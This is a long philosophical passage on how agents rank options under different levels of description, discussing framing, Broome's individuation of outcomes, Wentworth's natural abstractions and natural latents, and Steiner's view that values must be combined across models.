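People's state spaces also have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. Old divisions can also persist in memory after a person's purposes have changed. Aronowitz concludes that human state spaces contain information about value that current rewards do not, and that this is best explained if dividing up the possibilities is part of valuing.

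That last step is the weakest. We can infer a robot's goal from its state space because a designer chose the state space to suit the goal. A division that comes from grammar supports no such inference, and German speakers who don't mark a change of direction need not care less about direction. Masha's case is more persuasive because her division came from something she once valued, but a habit can outlast the value that produced it. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether past values persist in this way. Goals also shape divisions. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, point out that hungry people tend to view objects in terms of whether they are edible, while cold people view the same objects in terms of whether they can produce heat. Divisions that change with a person's goals merely reflect those goals, so Aronowitz's argument depends on divisions that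 stay the same when goals change.

Masha's two questions can also lead to different dinners without any conflict in her values. Suppose she values a spicy meat dish at 6, a mild meat dish at 2, a spicy dairy dish at 5 and a mild dairy dish at 4, and that she picks the category with the higher average and then takes whatever dish in it is available. Dairy averages 4.5 and meat 4, so the first question leads her to dairy. Spicy food averages 5.5 and mild food 3, so the second may lead her to the spicy meat dish, even though her utility function is the same. Aronowitz could accept this, because on her account the old value shows in which question Masha asks.

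The example also helps explain why Aronowitz restricts her claim to bounded agents, those with limited time and computing power. In Jeffrey's theory an option keeps its value however the agent divides the possibilities, but this doesn't help an agent that never considers the option. An ideal agent would compare all four dishes, so it wouldn't matter which question it started with. People can't compare every option each time they make a decision. Rebuilding a state space whenever their values changed would take a lot of time and computing power, and they would have to translate everything they had learned into the new divisions. The effort could also be wasted if the old values came back.

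Aronowitz doesn't think conflict between the two kinds of value is harmless. In another of her examples, Hamza always picks the option that helps birds most, but when choosing windows, he sorts them into single- and double-pane even though he knows their coating matters more to birds. On the simple reward theory, he values birds fully and should fix his planning. If he consistently divides up his options in ways like this, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. She thinks he could restore coherence by changing either how he divides up his options or what he explicitly values. Another character, Zaid, starts out indifferent to birds but picks up his brother's habit of dividing the world according to what matters to them. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure readers will find this intuitive.

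They have grounds for doubt, because a hunter and a conservationist both need to know where birds nest. Zaid could have learned much the same divisions from a brother who hunted birds. A state space shows which differences matter to someone, but often doesn't show which side they prefer.

### Orwell's soldier and Agamemnon's daughter

Schick's *Understanding Action* (1991) opens with George Orwell's account of going out to snipe at the enemy during the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of the Fascist trench and ran along the parapet, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

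The usual theory of action explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. Orwell wanted to shoot Fascists and presumably still believed that the man was one, so by that theory he should have fired. Schick adds a third element, which he calls an understanding, to describe how the agent sees the situation and the options. Orwell could still believe that he was aiming at an enemy soldier while seeing the shot as killing a fellow creature. Schick thinks that Aristotle would have endorsed Orwell's explanation, although people usually cite only the part of Aristotle's analysis that pairs beliefs with desires.

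A defender of the usual theory could say that when the man appeared, Orwell learned that he was helpless, and that Orwell already did not want to shoot helpless men. The reply is that Orwell must have known all along that enemy soldiers wore trousers and were sometimes caught half-dressed. I find it hard to tell from the story alone which is right. Even if understandings explain what people do, a change of understanding may not be a good reason to act differently.

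José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that the description of an option can be part of what is valued. His main examples come from literature. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet can't sail for Troy unless Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences quasi-cyclical when an agent prefers an option to some alternative under one description but prefers the alternative under another, while knowing that both descriptions fit the same option. In most experiments on framing, by contrast, people don't notice that the descriptions are equivalent.

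The agent that would keep Ann's chair for its wood but repair it for its sturdiness fits this pattern too.

Bermúdez argues that people have preferences about outcomes only as they frame them, and that some reasons have force only within a frame. Someone who considers a hard decision in only one frame will therefore miss reasons that bear on it, but considering several frames may leave them with opposed preferences. Bermúdez thinks these preferences are rational because the process that led to them is. Dohrn (2024) reports in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* that Bermúdez requires the frames not to contradict one another or rest on false beliefs.

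Bermúdez's article on the subject in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* drew 27 commentaries, and many of the critics accepted that framing matters but denied that it produces opposed preferences. Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. On their account, Agamemnon dislikes one aspect of the sacrifice, values another, and has to trade them off. Francesco Guala, in a commentary that Dohrn discusses, accepts that Macbeth can want to be king and also want not to murder a king, but treats these as conflicting desires that Macbeth has to resolve before he has a preference.

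### A change of level or a change of emphasis

Bermúdez's literary cases involve little change in the level of description. Whether Agamemnon thinks about his daughter or about the goddess, he has the same two options and knows the same facts about them, but each frame emphasizes different facts. Similarly, when one person calls a law on gun ownership interference and another calls it safety, they describe the law at the same level but emphasize different aspects of it.

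Masha's questions do change the distinctions she uses. "Spicy" and "mild" separate dishes that she groups together under "meat", so she has two coarse descriptions of lunch, neither finer than the other. Orwell's distinctions change less. The word "Fascist" separates the man in the trench from Orwell's own side, whereas "fellow-creature" groups them together. But Masha doesn't rank any single dish in two ways, and Orwell may simply have changed his mind.

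One of Bermúdez's cases has both features. Two people are in a car stuck in the snow, and each can dig or stay inside. Dohrn gives the payoffs and sets out how one of them would rank the results as an individual (the "I" frame) and as a member of a team (the "we" frame).

| What happens | Payoff to me, to you | Rank in the "I" frame | Rank in the "we" frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| I stay, you dig | 4, 1 | 1 | 2 (tie) |
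| We both dig | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| I dig, you stay | 1, 4 | 3 | 2 (tie) |
| We both stay | 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |

The "we" ranking depends only on how many people dig, just as the coarse description of three coins depended only on the number of heads. "One person digs" is a cell containing two fine states. The team member values them equally, but the individual does not. The two rankings also disagree about whether it's better for both to dig or for you to dig alone. Someone who treats both rankings as overall verdicts therefore has a cross-level inconsistency in the strict sense.

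The example doesn't show that this is rational. If the team only cared about its total payoff, it would prefer one digger, with a total of 5, to two, with a total of 4. The "we" ranking puts two diggers first because it includes fairness, and an individual can care about fairness without thinking as a team. Suppose feeling bad about staying in the car while you dug would lower my payoff from 4 to 1. I would then prefer to dig with you, for a payoff of 2, and would need only one ranking. Bermúdez could reply that I only care about fairness when I think of us as a team. That may be true, but it leaves open whether I should go back to the old ranking when I stop thinking that way.

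### Broome's different outcomes

My bad feeling about leaving you to dig is part of the outcome, and once we count it, the apparent inconsistency disappears. The economist and philosopher John Broome gave a general account of such cases in *Weighing Goods* (1991). On his account, if two descriptions mark a difference that matters, they describe two outcomes, which an agent may value differently.

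Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down mountaineering, not when he has turned down Rome. If we count these two ways of staying at home as separate outcomes, Maurice has four outcomes to rank, and his preferences are not circular.

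The same method works for some versions of the chair example. Suppose Ann keeps the chair as it is after talking to a restorer but repairs it after talking to a carpenter. She might value a kept chair at 0.5 and a repaired one at 0.9, but feel that repairing it just after the restorer had reminded her of her grandmother would be a small betrayal, which lowers the value of repair by 0.6. Repair is then worth 0.3 after the restorer's visit and 0.9 after the carpenter's, so a single utility function yields both choices. Her choices are consistent with extensionality because repairing the chair has different results for her in the two situations.

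In the original table, by contrast, the agent's choice of words changes nothing about the chair, so Broome would put its wood, its sturdiness and Ann's liking for it into one outcome and treat the case as an ordinary trade-off. Because there is only one outcome, an agent that refuses to make the trade-off can't appeal to a second.

A standard worry about Broome's method is that it makes consistency too easy. An agent might choose to keep the chair rather than repair it, to repair it rather than swap it, and to swap it rather than keep it. If each outcome is defined partly by the option the agent turned down, "keeping the chair instead of repairing it" and "keeping the chair instead of swapping it" are different outcomes. Repairing and swapping each divide in the same way, which makes six outcomes in all. Each of the six appears in only one of the agent's three choices, so the choices can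 no longer form a cycle. Outcomes can be redescribed this way for any pattern of choices, so the rule against cyclical preferences then forbids nothing.

Broome answers that two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to care whether he has been a coward, staying at home can be two different outcomes. Otherwise it is only one, and his preferences are cyclical. Likewise, an agent that chooses in a circle among chairs must point to something about turning down the repair that it would be reasonable to mind.

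Broome recognises that the axioms of decision theory can't determine which differences it's rational to care about, so someone has to decide. He uses this as an argument against the view, usually traced to David Hume, that preferences need only be consistent to be rational. So when we compare levels of description, we can't tell whether two descriptions mark different outcomes until we know whether the difference between them is worth caring about. Two chairs with different atoms and the same history might count as one outcome, while an heirloom and a perfect replica might count as two.

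One could try to avoid such judgements by treating outcomes as different whenever the agent prefers one to the other. Some preferences would still be inconsistent under this rule. If our circular chooser says it doesn't care whether it keeps the chair instead of repairing it or instead of swapping it, the two ways of keeping the chair count as one outcome. If it is also indifferent between the two versions of repairing and between the two versions of swapping, its preferences are circular again. But we would have to take the agent's word for its indifference, because no one can offer it a choice between having turned down one thing and having turned down another.

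### The agent who knows it is one chair

Broome's method does not help an agent that hears from the restorer and the carpenter at once. The agent knows that they are talking about the same chair, but it still has two opposed verdicts, to keep the chair and to repair it, and it has to act.

Dohrn argues that such an agent can't choose rationally, because whatever it does, it knows of an alternative that it prefers. He points out that Bermúdez considers ordinary cyclical preferences irrational for the same reason. Dohrn distinguishes whether people form their preferences rationally from whether those preferences can rationally guide action. His example is Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who spends a night deciding whether to give himself up. Doing so would save a man who faces punishment in his place, but staying free would let him go on helping a town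 that depends on him, and a dying woman and her child. Dohrn thinks that Valjean is right to look at the choice under several descriptions, but that two opposed preferences would leave him with no rational way to act in the morning.

Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, adds that Bermúdez's agents know that their descriptions refer to the same outcome, considered apart from any framing. This undermines the claim that they can have preferences only about framed outcomes. Someone who knows that the old wood and the weak seat belong to one chair can already think about that chair and ask what to do with it.

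In *Frames and rationality* (2022), his response to the commentators, Bermúdez maintains that a rational agent can have more than one all-things-considered ranking if some of its reasons can't be considered together. Stepping back from a frame can weaken the reasons that belong to it, so a neutral ranking may leave something out. Dohrn answers that this shows only that some reasons can't influence a neutral ranking, not that the agent's preferences come in frames. An agent can also step back without losing so much. Someone who shops just after lunch doesn't feel hungry but can still buy dinner, because they remember what hunger is like. Ann, thinking about sturdiness, can likewise remember how much the old wood meant to her five minutes ago and give that some weight.

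Another reply is that the agent should act on whichever description is most vivid at the time. Richard Pettigrew, one of the commentators, thinks that an agent who does this has just moved from one coherent ranking to another. Dohrn objects that it leaves the decision to chance. If the agent instead has a good way to tell which description ought to be vivid, it should follow that one, and the opposed preference becomes irrelevant to the decision. Bermúdez told Dohrn that acting on quasi-cyclical preferences may not be fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary. That makes it easier to believe that such preferences exist, but it also weakens the case that they are rational.

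I think the best reply is to give up the claim that the agent has two final verdicts. On this account, the agent has real reasons under each description but has not yet worked out what they add up to. It is ambivalent, much as Aronowitz takes Masha to be, and may resolve the conflict by changing what it cares about at either level. Until then, it can keep the chair without sitting on it, which leaves it free to repair or swap the chair later, whereas throwing out the old wood can't be undone. An undecided agent therefore has a reason, found in neither ranking, to keep the chair.

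## The view that natural abstractions pick out the level that counts

An undecided agent could decide if it had a reason to trust one level's ranking over the others. Some researchers in agent foundations hope that the natural abstraction hypothesis provides that reason. If the concepts that many minds converge on are also the ones people's values are about, a person who ranks chairs by their molecules is using the wrong level. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has done much of the work on this idea, partly because of a puzzle about what values refer to.

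### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what the inputs to a person's utility function are. They can't be sense data, because people care about things they will never observe. Someone may hope that strangers on another continent are happy, and a miserable stranger's convincing smile wouldn't satisfy that hope. Complete physical states don't seem to be the inputs either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth writes, "I don't directly care about molecules", though he grants that the things he values depend in principle on the low-level state of the world.

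On his account, values are functions of latent variables in the person's own model of the world. A latent variable helps explain what the person observes but is never observed directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent variables, because only light and sound reach a person's eyes and ears. The positions of the atoms in a tree are latent too, and nobody could work them out from a video of it, so the claim that values depend on latent variables doesn't imply that they are about objects rather than molecules.

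An agent can value latent variables it never thinks about. Suppose the total value of the world is a sum with one term for each person, and a choice affects only one person's term. The agent can choose well by comparing that term under each option, without estimating the sum. This partly answers the worry that a limited agent could never evaluate a whole world, but only for values that can be split into separate terms like this.

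A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to actually be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what in the world would satisfy this preference. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and to explain what "correspond" means.

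Wentworth considers an AI system that tries to help a person. The system may predict badly if it relies on the person's model, but a better model of its own may not contain the quantities the person values. Asking the person to rank pictures of possible worlds isn't safe either. They will mark down a world with a massacre only if the pictures show the massacre, so the system may conclude that they only mind seeing massacres in the news.

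A review posted below the essay compares this problem to de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that it involves two minds rather than one mind that changes its model. A single agent with a multi-level model also faces a version of the problem. Whenever it thinks in molecular terms, it has to find the chair, and Ann's liking for it, among the molecules.

The reviewer also sketches a solution in which the agent never gives up its original model, like the agent that always keeps the model in which it first defined its values. Here, however, the original model is loose and leaves the laws of the world partly open. Every more detailed model the agent considers must come with a map ι from the detailed states to the loose ones, and the map must fit the way the states change over time. If *r* is the value function on the loose model, a detailed state *s* has the value *r*(ι(*s*)). This gives the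 agent one value function under all its detailed models, but only because it refuses to consider any model without such a map.

Wentworth would rather base the correspondence on patterns in the world. He points out that the concept of a tree matches a pattern that recurs in many places on Earth. An alien with a very different model could still notice this pattern and work out that examining one tree gives information about others.

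### From natural abstractions to a privileged level

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 research plan, divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily thought and language. The third is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

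A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. For balls bouncing around in a box without losing energy, the summary is the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. No other information remains useful for long, because the motion is chaotic and the slightest uncertainty about where the balls started soon grows into complete uncertainty about where they are. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It has something like 10²³ particles, but six numbers fix its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

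His telephone theorem makes part of this precise for worlds like ours, in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Information that travels far has to pass through many layers of neighbours, like a message whispered down a line of children. In the limit, only information that the layers conserve almost perfectly gets through.

Wentworth also cites how children learn words as evidence for natural abstractions. If an image consists of a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible images into apples and non-apples. A child who started with no idea which of these the word "apple" meant would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, but real children need one or two. They must already have a short list of things that words could mean. This is good evidence that the list exists, but weaker evidence that it comes from the structure of the world, because it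 could also come from the human brain that all children share.

These claims are all about concepts, so showing that one level is privileged takes a further argument. It might start from the premise that a person's values take latent variables in the person's model as inputs. If the hypothesis is true, most of those variables are natural abstractions, which correspond to something other minds could also find. The argument would conclude that the person's ranking in terms of natural abstractions expresses what they want, and that a ranking in any other terms is at best a guide to it. In the case of Ann's chair, this would rule out the molecular ranking, because "my grandmother's chair" is a high-level description.

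This view depends largely on whether people's concepts are natural. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* finds this easier to believe of trees than of justice, because ideas of justice probably come largely from social instincts with a long and accidental history. Another reader accepts that useful abstractions exist but doubts that they are unique, citing competing schools of thought in the sciences. Wentworth agrees that people with different needs use different abstractions, and that islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people can't have intuitive notions of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount, and a rough indication is enough to show which notion someone means. He thinks the finer distinctions some people make between kinds of snow are just as unambiguous, so his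 reply doesn't settle whether the hypothesis selects a single level.

### Mediation and redundancy

The hypothesis needs a test for which summaries are natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply one by asking when an agent can be sure that its own concepts also appear in another agent's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned to predict the same environment. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal workings. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a 2024 post, gives an example in which Alice explains a string of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large, messy neural network.

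Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob agree on predictions. They give the same probability to every possible set of observations of the things in question, though they may disagree about the rest of the world.
2. They agree on a way to divide those observations into parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The parts will often be separate places or times, but they need not be.
3. Each agent's latent variable mediates between the parts. A variable Λ mediates if the parts are independent of each other once its value is known, so that P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ) for every value λ.

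A variable mediates between the parts if it accounts for all the dependence between them. It is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) both give its value. A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

A raffle ticket torn in two is a simple case. Both halves carry the same number, and each has its own scratches. A reader can get the number from either half, so the number is redundant. Once the reader knows it, they can't learn anything more about one half from the other, so the number also mediates between them.

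Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container. Take two small chunks of the gas, well apart from each other. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the two estimates agree, so temperature is redundant to a close approximation. Chaos has removed any other connection between the molecules in one chunk and those in the other, so temperature also mediates. Other facts about the gas fail one condition or both:

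| Variable | Mediates between the chunks? | Determined by each chunk alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Exact state of one chunk | Yes | No |
| Whether the gas is warmer than 20 °C | No | Yes, unless it is very close to 20 °C |
| Position of one molecule | No | No |

The exact state of one chunk trivially mediates between the two, because someone who knows everything about that chunk can't learn more about it from the other. Knowing only that the gas is warmer than 20 °C isn't enough for mediation, because someone who then measured 35 °C in one chunk would still learn something about the other.

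The parts can also be the same system at two different times. If a system conserves some quantity while everything else gets thoroughly mixed up, the conserved quantity is approximately a natural latent between its earlier and later states.

### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines every variable redundant across them. Wentworth and Lorell explain that any information the parts share has to go through the mediator. Each part contains the redundant variable, so the mediator must contain it too.

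The proof is short when there are two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Let *M* be the mediator and *R* the redundant variable, and suppose that *M* does not determine *R*. Then for some value of *M*, *R* could be either *a* or *b*, with probabilities *p* and *q* that are both above zero. Because *R* is redundant, it can be read from either part alone, and the two readings always agree. But the parts are independent given *M*, so the readings are too, and the chance that *X*₁ gives *a* while *X*₂ gives *b* is *p* × *q*, which is above zero. This contradicts their always agreeing, so *M* determines *R*.

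Suppose Alice's variable is a natural latent. It is redundant, and Bob's variable mediates by assumption, so Bob's variable determines hers. This holds for any mediator Bob might choose, including ones Alice couldn't have imagined. In the die example, if some pattern of activity in Bob's network mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that pattern must encode the die's bias, however confusing the rest of the network looks. It may also encode other things. If the pattern were redundant but didn't mediate, the bias would determine the pattern instead, and the pattern might contain only part of the bias, such as how often the die shows a one or a two. When both agents have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other.

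The converse also holds, so no other mediator has this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, since it mediates trivially, just as the exact state of one chunk of gas does. If Alice's variable is to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so it must be a function of *X*₂ too. That makes Alice's variable redundant, and since it already mediates, it is a natural latent. The assumption that it mediates is essential, because a variable that always equals 7 is also a function of everything Bob could use, but it carries no information.

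A concept that isn't a natural latent may still appear in Bob's model, but Alice can't count on it. Some pairs of parts have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when some quantity, like the number on the raffle ticket, can always be calculated from either part alone, and the parts are independent once that quantity is known.

### Coins, and what approximation allows

Real systems rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the redundant variable that remains after seeing one part. The mediation error is the information that the parts still share once the mediator is known. If the mediation error is *m* and the redundancy error is at most *e* for each of two parts, then the uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator,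 is at most *m* + 2*e*. Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only a small error in the conclusion.

They work through a case in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever face came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

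Carol can be uncertain only when the bias is close to a half. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the uncertain cases make up about 6 per cent of the range, and in those cases she is uncertain by roughly one bit. That suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits, and an exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful proof, using the fact that the first batch determines its own median perfectly, lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

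The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so it helps to use a few large parts. If each of a thousand die rolls is a separate part, the bound is poor, because one roll is weak evidence of the die's bias. The bound is much better if the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500.

Even a little noise rules out an exact natural latent. Suppose the two halves of a raffle ticket are always the same colour, either red or blue with equal probability. The colour is one bit of information that can be read from either half. Now suppose the printer chooses the colour of the second half at random in 1 per cent of cases. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from 2026, calculates that the halves still share 0.955 bits in the statistical sense. But no quantity that varies between tickets can now be read with certainty from either half, because every combination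 of colours is possible. A quantity that always came out the same from both halves, even when one was red and the other blue, would have to be the same for every ticket.

The errors can also have a lower limit. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, the sequel, supposes that Alice and Bob each watch a long series of rolls of one biased die. The bias mediates perfectly, but Alice can't determine it exactly from her own rolls. If she could also see Bob's, her sample would double and the variance of her estimate would halve, which would give her half a bit more information about the bias, however long the series are. The post finds a similar limit for pairs of measurements that follow a bell curve and are almost perfectly correlated. A variable that accounts for everything they share has an error of about half a bit when estimated from one of them. Allowing a little of both errors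 reduces each to about a fifth of a bit, but no further. The post counts only the information that the other part could still add, which is a more lenient measure than Wentworth and Lorell's. These limits hardly matter for a concept that carries dozens of bits, like a precise temperature, but they show that even the standard examples of natural latents are only approximately natural.

The assumption that the agents agree on predictions is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the message, with a million bits of content, while Bob's is empty because the input and output have nothing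 in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions is only about 50 bits.

It is fair to object that Alice and Bob don't nearly agree, and the post suggests that this divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. Another repair is to have each agent use a different latent variable, made of fresh random guesses at each end of the channel given the other. The two variables then differ by only about 100 bits in what they imply about the channel. The example matters for an agent with several levels because its coarse models are approximations. Their predictions will not match those of its finer models exactly, and even if the mismatch is small by one measure, the concepts can differ greatly.

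### Three kinds of foundation

Translation is only one reason to call a concept natural. Most people would agree that a water bottle is a thing in a way that its left half isn't, and Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* distinguishes three ways to explain why.

Natural abstractions may pick out the level that counts because they can be translated between different models, which the theorem about natural latents is meant to establish. Agents need matching concepts to communicate. An agent also benefits from basing its goals on concepts that will still work after it learns more and its model changes.

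The structure of the environment may pick out the level that counts. Temperature and pressure are useful to many kinds of agents because the gas itself loses nearly all other information about its initial state. The telephone theorem describes this kind of loss, and Wentworth thinks a fuller account would also show what form the surviving information takes and how it divides into separate pieces.

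Or it may lie in the structure of minds. Different training processes might produce systems with the same internal representations, because the great majority of systems that perform a task well happen to use them. Wentworth offers this as a conjecture, and the evidence from neural networks comes later.

Wentworth thinks the ideal would be to develop all three and show that they give the same answer, which would be strong evidence that the concepts they pick out are natural. That seems right, because the three could easily give different answers. For example, a concept could be common to many minds because of how we train them, without being the best summary of anything in the world. There is little to compare at present, because only translatability has a theorem that gives both necessary and sufficient conditions, and he has no comparable result about minds.

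A reader of the post doubts that the structure of minds will lead to human concepts at all, because people divide up the same concept differently in different contexts, while the interfaces inside a fixed system stay where they are. If that is right, natural abstractions are less likely to settle conflicts between levels, since the agent in such a conflict divides things differently depending on the context.

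### What the theorem gives an agent with several levels

The theorem applies to a single agent if Alice and Bob stand for two of its models. Suppose the agent values some quantity Λ in its model of objects, and Λ is a natural latent between two parts of the world. Suppose its molecular model makes the same predictions about those parts and contains a variable Λ′ that mediates between them. Then Λ = *g*(Λ′) for some function *g*, so the agent can evaluate an option in molecular terms as *u*(*g*(Λ′)) and get the same value as *u*(Λ). If the agent later replaces the molecular model with a better one that meets the same conditions, there will be another such function for the new model.

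This improves on de Blanc's method, which can split one new state between two old ones. When the conditions hold exactly, a natural latent has one definite counterpart, so the agent has nothing to split. But the guarantee is only that *g* exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words or variables refer to which natural latents.

It isn't yet clear that the theorem covers chairs. Sturdiness is much more complex than temperature or the bias of a coin. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably require more complicated structures, built from several latent variables that are natural under different conditions.

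Suppose, though, that sturdiness is a natural latent between how the chair bears a load this week and how it bears one next week, and that Ann's liking is a natural latent between what she says about the chair and how often she sits in it. Both quantities then carry over when the agent changes its model, and the agent can find both in its molecular description. But it still ranks the repaired chair first by sturdiness and the new chair first by Ann's liking. The theorem ensures that each value keeps its meaning from one level to another, but it gives no way to compare the two values.

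To get a rule for conflicts, the agent needs a further premise, such as that only values attached to natural latents should count. This premise would settle a conflict between sturdiness and the exact arrangement of the molecules. One could defend it on the grounds that goals built on natural latents will keep working as the agent learns. That is a good reason to give such goals to an agent one is designing, or to prefer them when forming new ones, but a much weaker reason for an agent to stop caring about something else it already values. Similarly, two people who share only a few hundred words of a language will talk about what those words cover, but they can still care about other things.

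The premise seems more plausible as a claim about people. If everything that people value is a natural abstraction, then they have no ranking by molecules that could conflict with their other rankings. But this doesn't resolve the conflict for an agent that does value molecules.

One of Wentworth's examples shows that naturalness and importance can differ widely. He imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. We would care a good deal whether the names were on it, though we might never find out and it would affect almost nothing else. A defender of the hypothesis can say that "a name on a plaque" is a natural concept, which we learned from plaques we have seen and then applied to this one. That explains how we can want such a thing, but our reason for wanting it has nothing to do with how much information we get from the plaque.

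The agent choosing Ann's chair is in a similar position once it has found its natural latents. It can identify a chair's sturdiness and Ann's liking for it in any adequate model, but it still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

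## The view that no level is privileged and their rankings must be combined

If no level's ranking should prevail, the agent has to combine them. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn what people value, thinks everyone is in this position. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts, he argues that people have no single set of true values. There are only different ways to model a person, and each yields somewhat different values. Steiner is responding to a common fear based on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. The fear is that an AI system will learn values slightly different from a person's true ones and pursue them until the two sets of values favour very different outcomes.

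### Several models of one person

A person is a physical system, and finding out what they value requires choosing a model of that system. In Steiner's example, "I like dancing" relies on a model whose units are chunks of a day, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. "I like tasting sugar" relies on a model of brief bodily sensations. Both models are legitimate because both help predict what the person does. Steiner compares such values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within its limits although it isn't fundamental physics.

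Steiner doesn't think the most detailed model should take precedence over the others. A model that reproduced every movement of someone's body might imply that whatever they did was what they wanted, or that they wanted to follow the laws of physics. The coarser models will almost unavoidably conflict, because people have to rely on simple rules that aren't always consistent with each other.

A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* makes a similar case with approximations of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still but harder to remember. The best choice depends on the task, and none of them is the true approximation. Another commenter, defending Wentworth's essay, replies with the example of a robot whose maker programmed its utility function. An observer could ascribe different goals to the robot when describing its circuits than when describing its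 code, but the maker's phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" still refers to one definite thing.

The robot example shows that an agent can have definite values even though observers can describe it in many ways. But the maker could also have programmed in three utility functions, one each for molecules, objects and agents. All three would be definite, and the robot would still need a way to choose a chair.

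The commenter who used pi was talking about the levels at which observers describe people, not the levels at which people describe the world. The argument therefore applies to Ann's chair only if Ann has to model herself to find out what she wants. She might think of herself as someone with a family history, or as someone who needs a safe place to sit. She could reasonably accept both models, but their usefulness for prediction doesn't show how much each should count. Steiner concedes that predictability isn't the same as importance. A person may be very consistent about trivial things and unsure about something they care about deeply.

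Steiner proposes consulting meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should model us and settle conflicts among our preferences. For example, someone who likes both dancing and sugar can see that they shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar. Steiner accepts that meta-preferences can also conflict and that the outcome of the process depends on its starting point. The last post in the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, lists comparing preferences across different models as an unsolved problem.

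### Votes and scores

The agent choosing Ann's chair could try to avoid that comparison by giving each level one vote. The molecular and agent levels put keeping the chair (K) above repairing it (R), the molecular and object levels put R above swapping it (S), and the object and agent levels put S above K. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting gives no ranking.

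Another way to vote is the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Every chair comes first once and second once, so all three tie at 3 points.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. Suppose a rule combines voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are. Suppose also that it puts one option above another whenever every voter does, and that its order for any two options depends only on how the voters order those two. Such a rule must always follow the strict preferences of one particular voter. If the voters are levels of description, that voter is a privileged level. Someone who thinks no level is privileged must give up one of the other conditions, or use more information than the order of the options.

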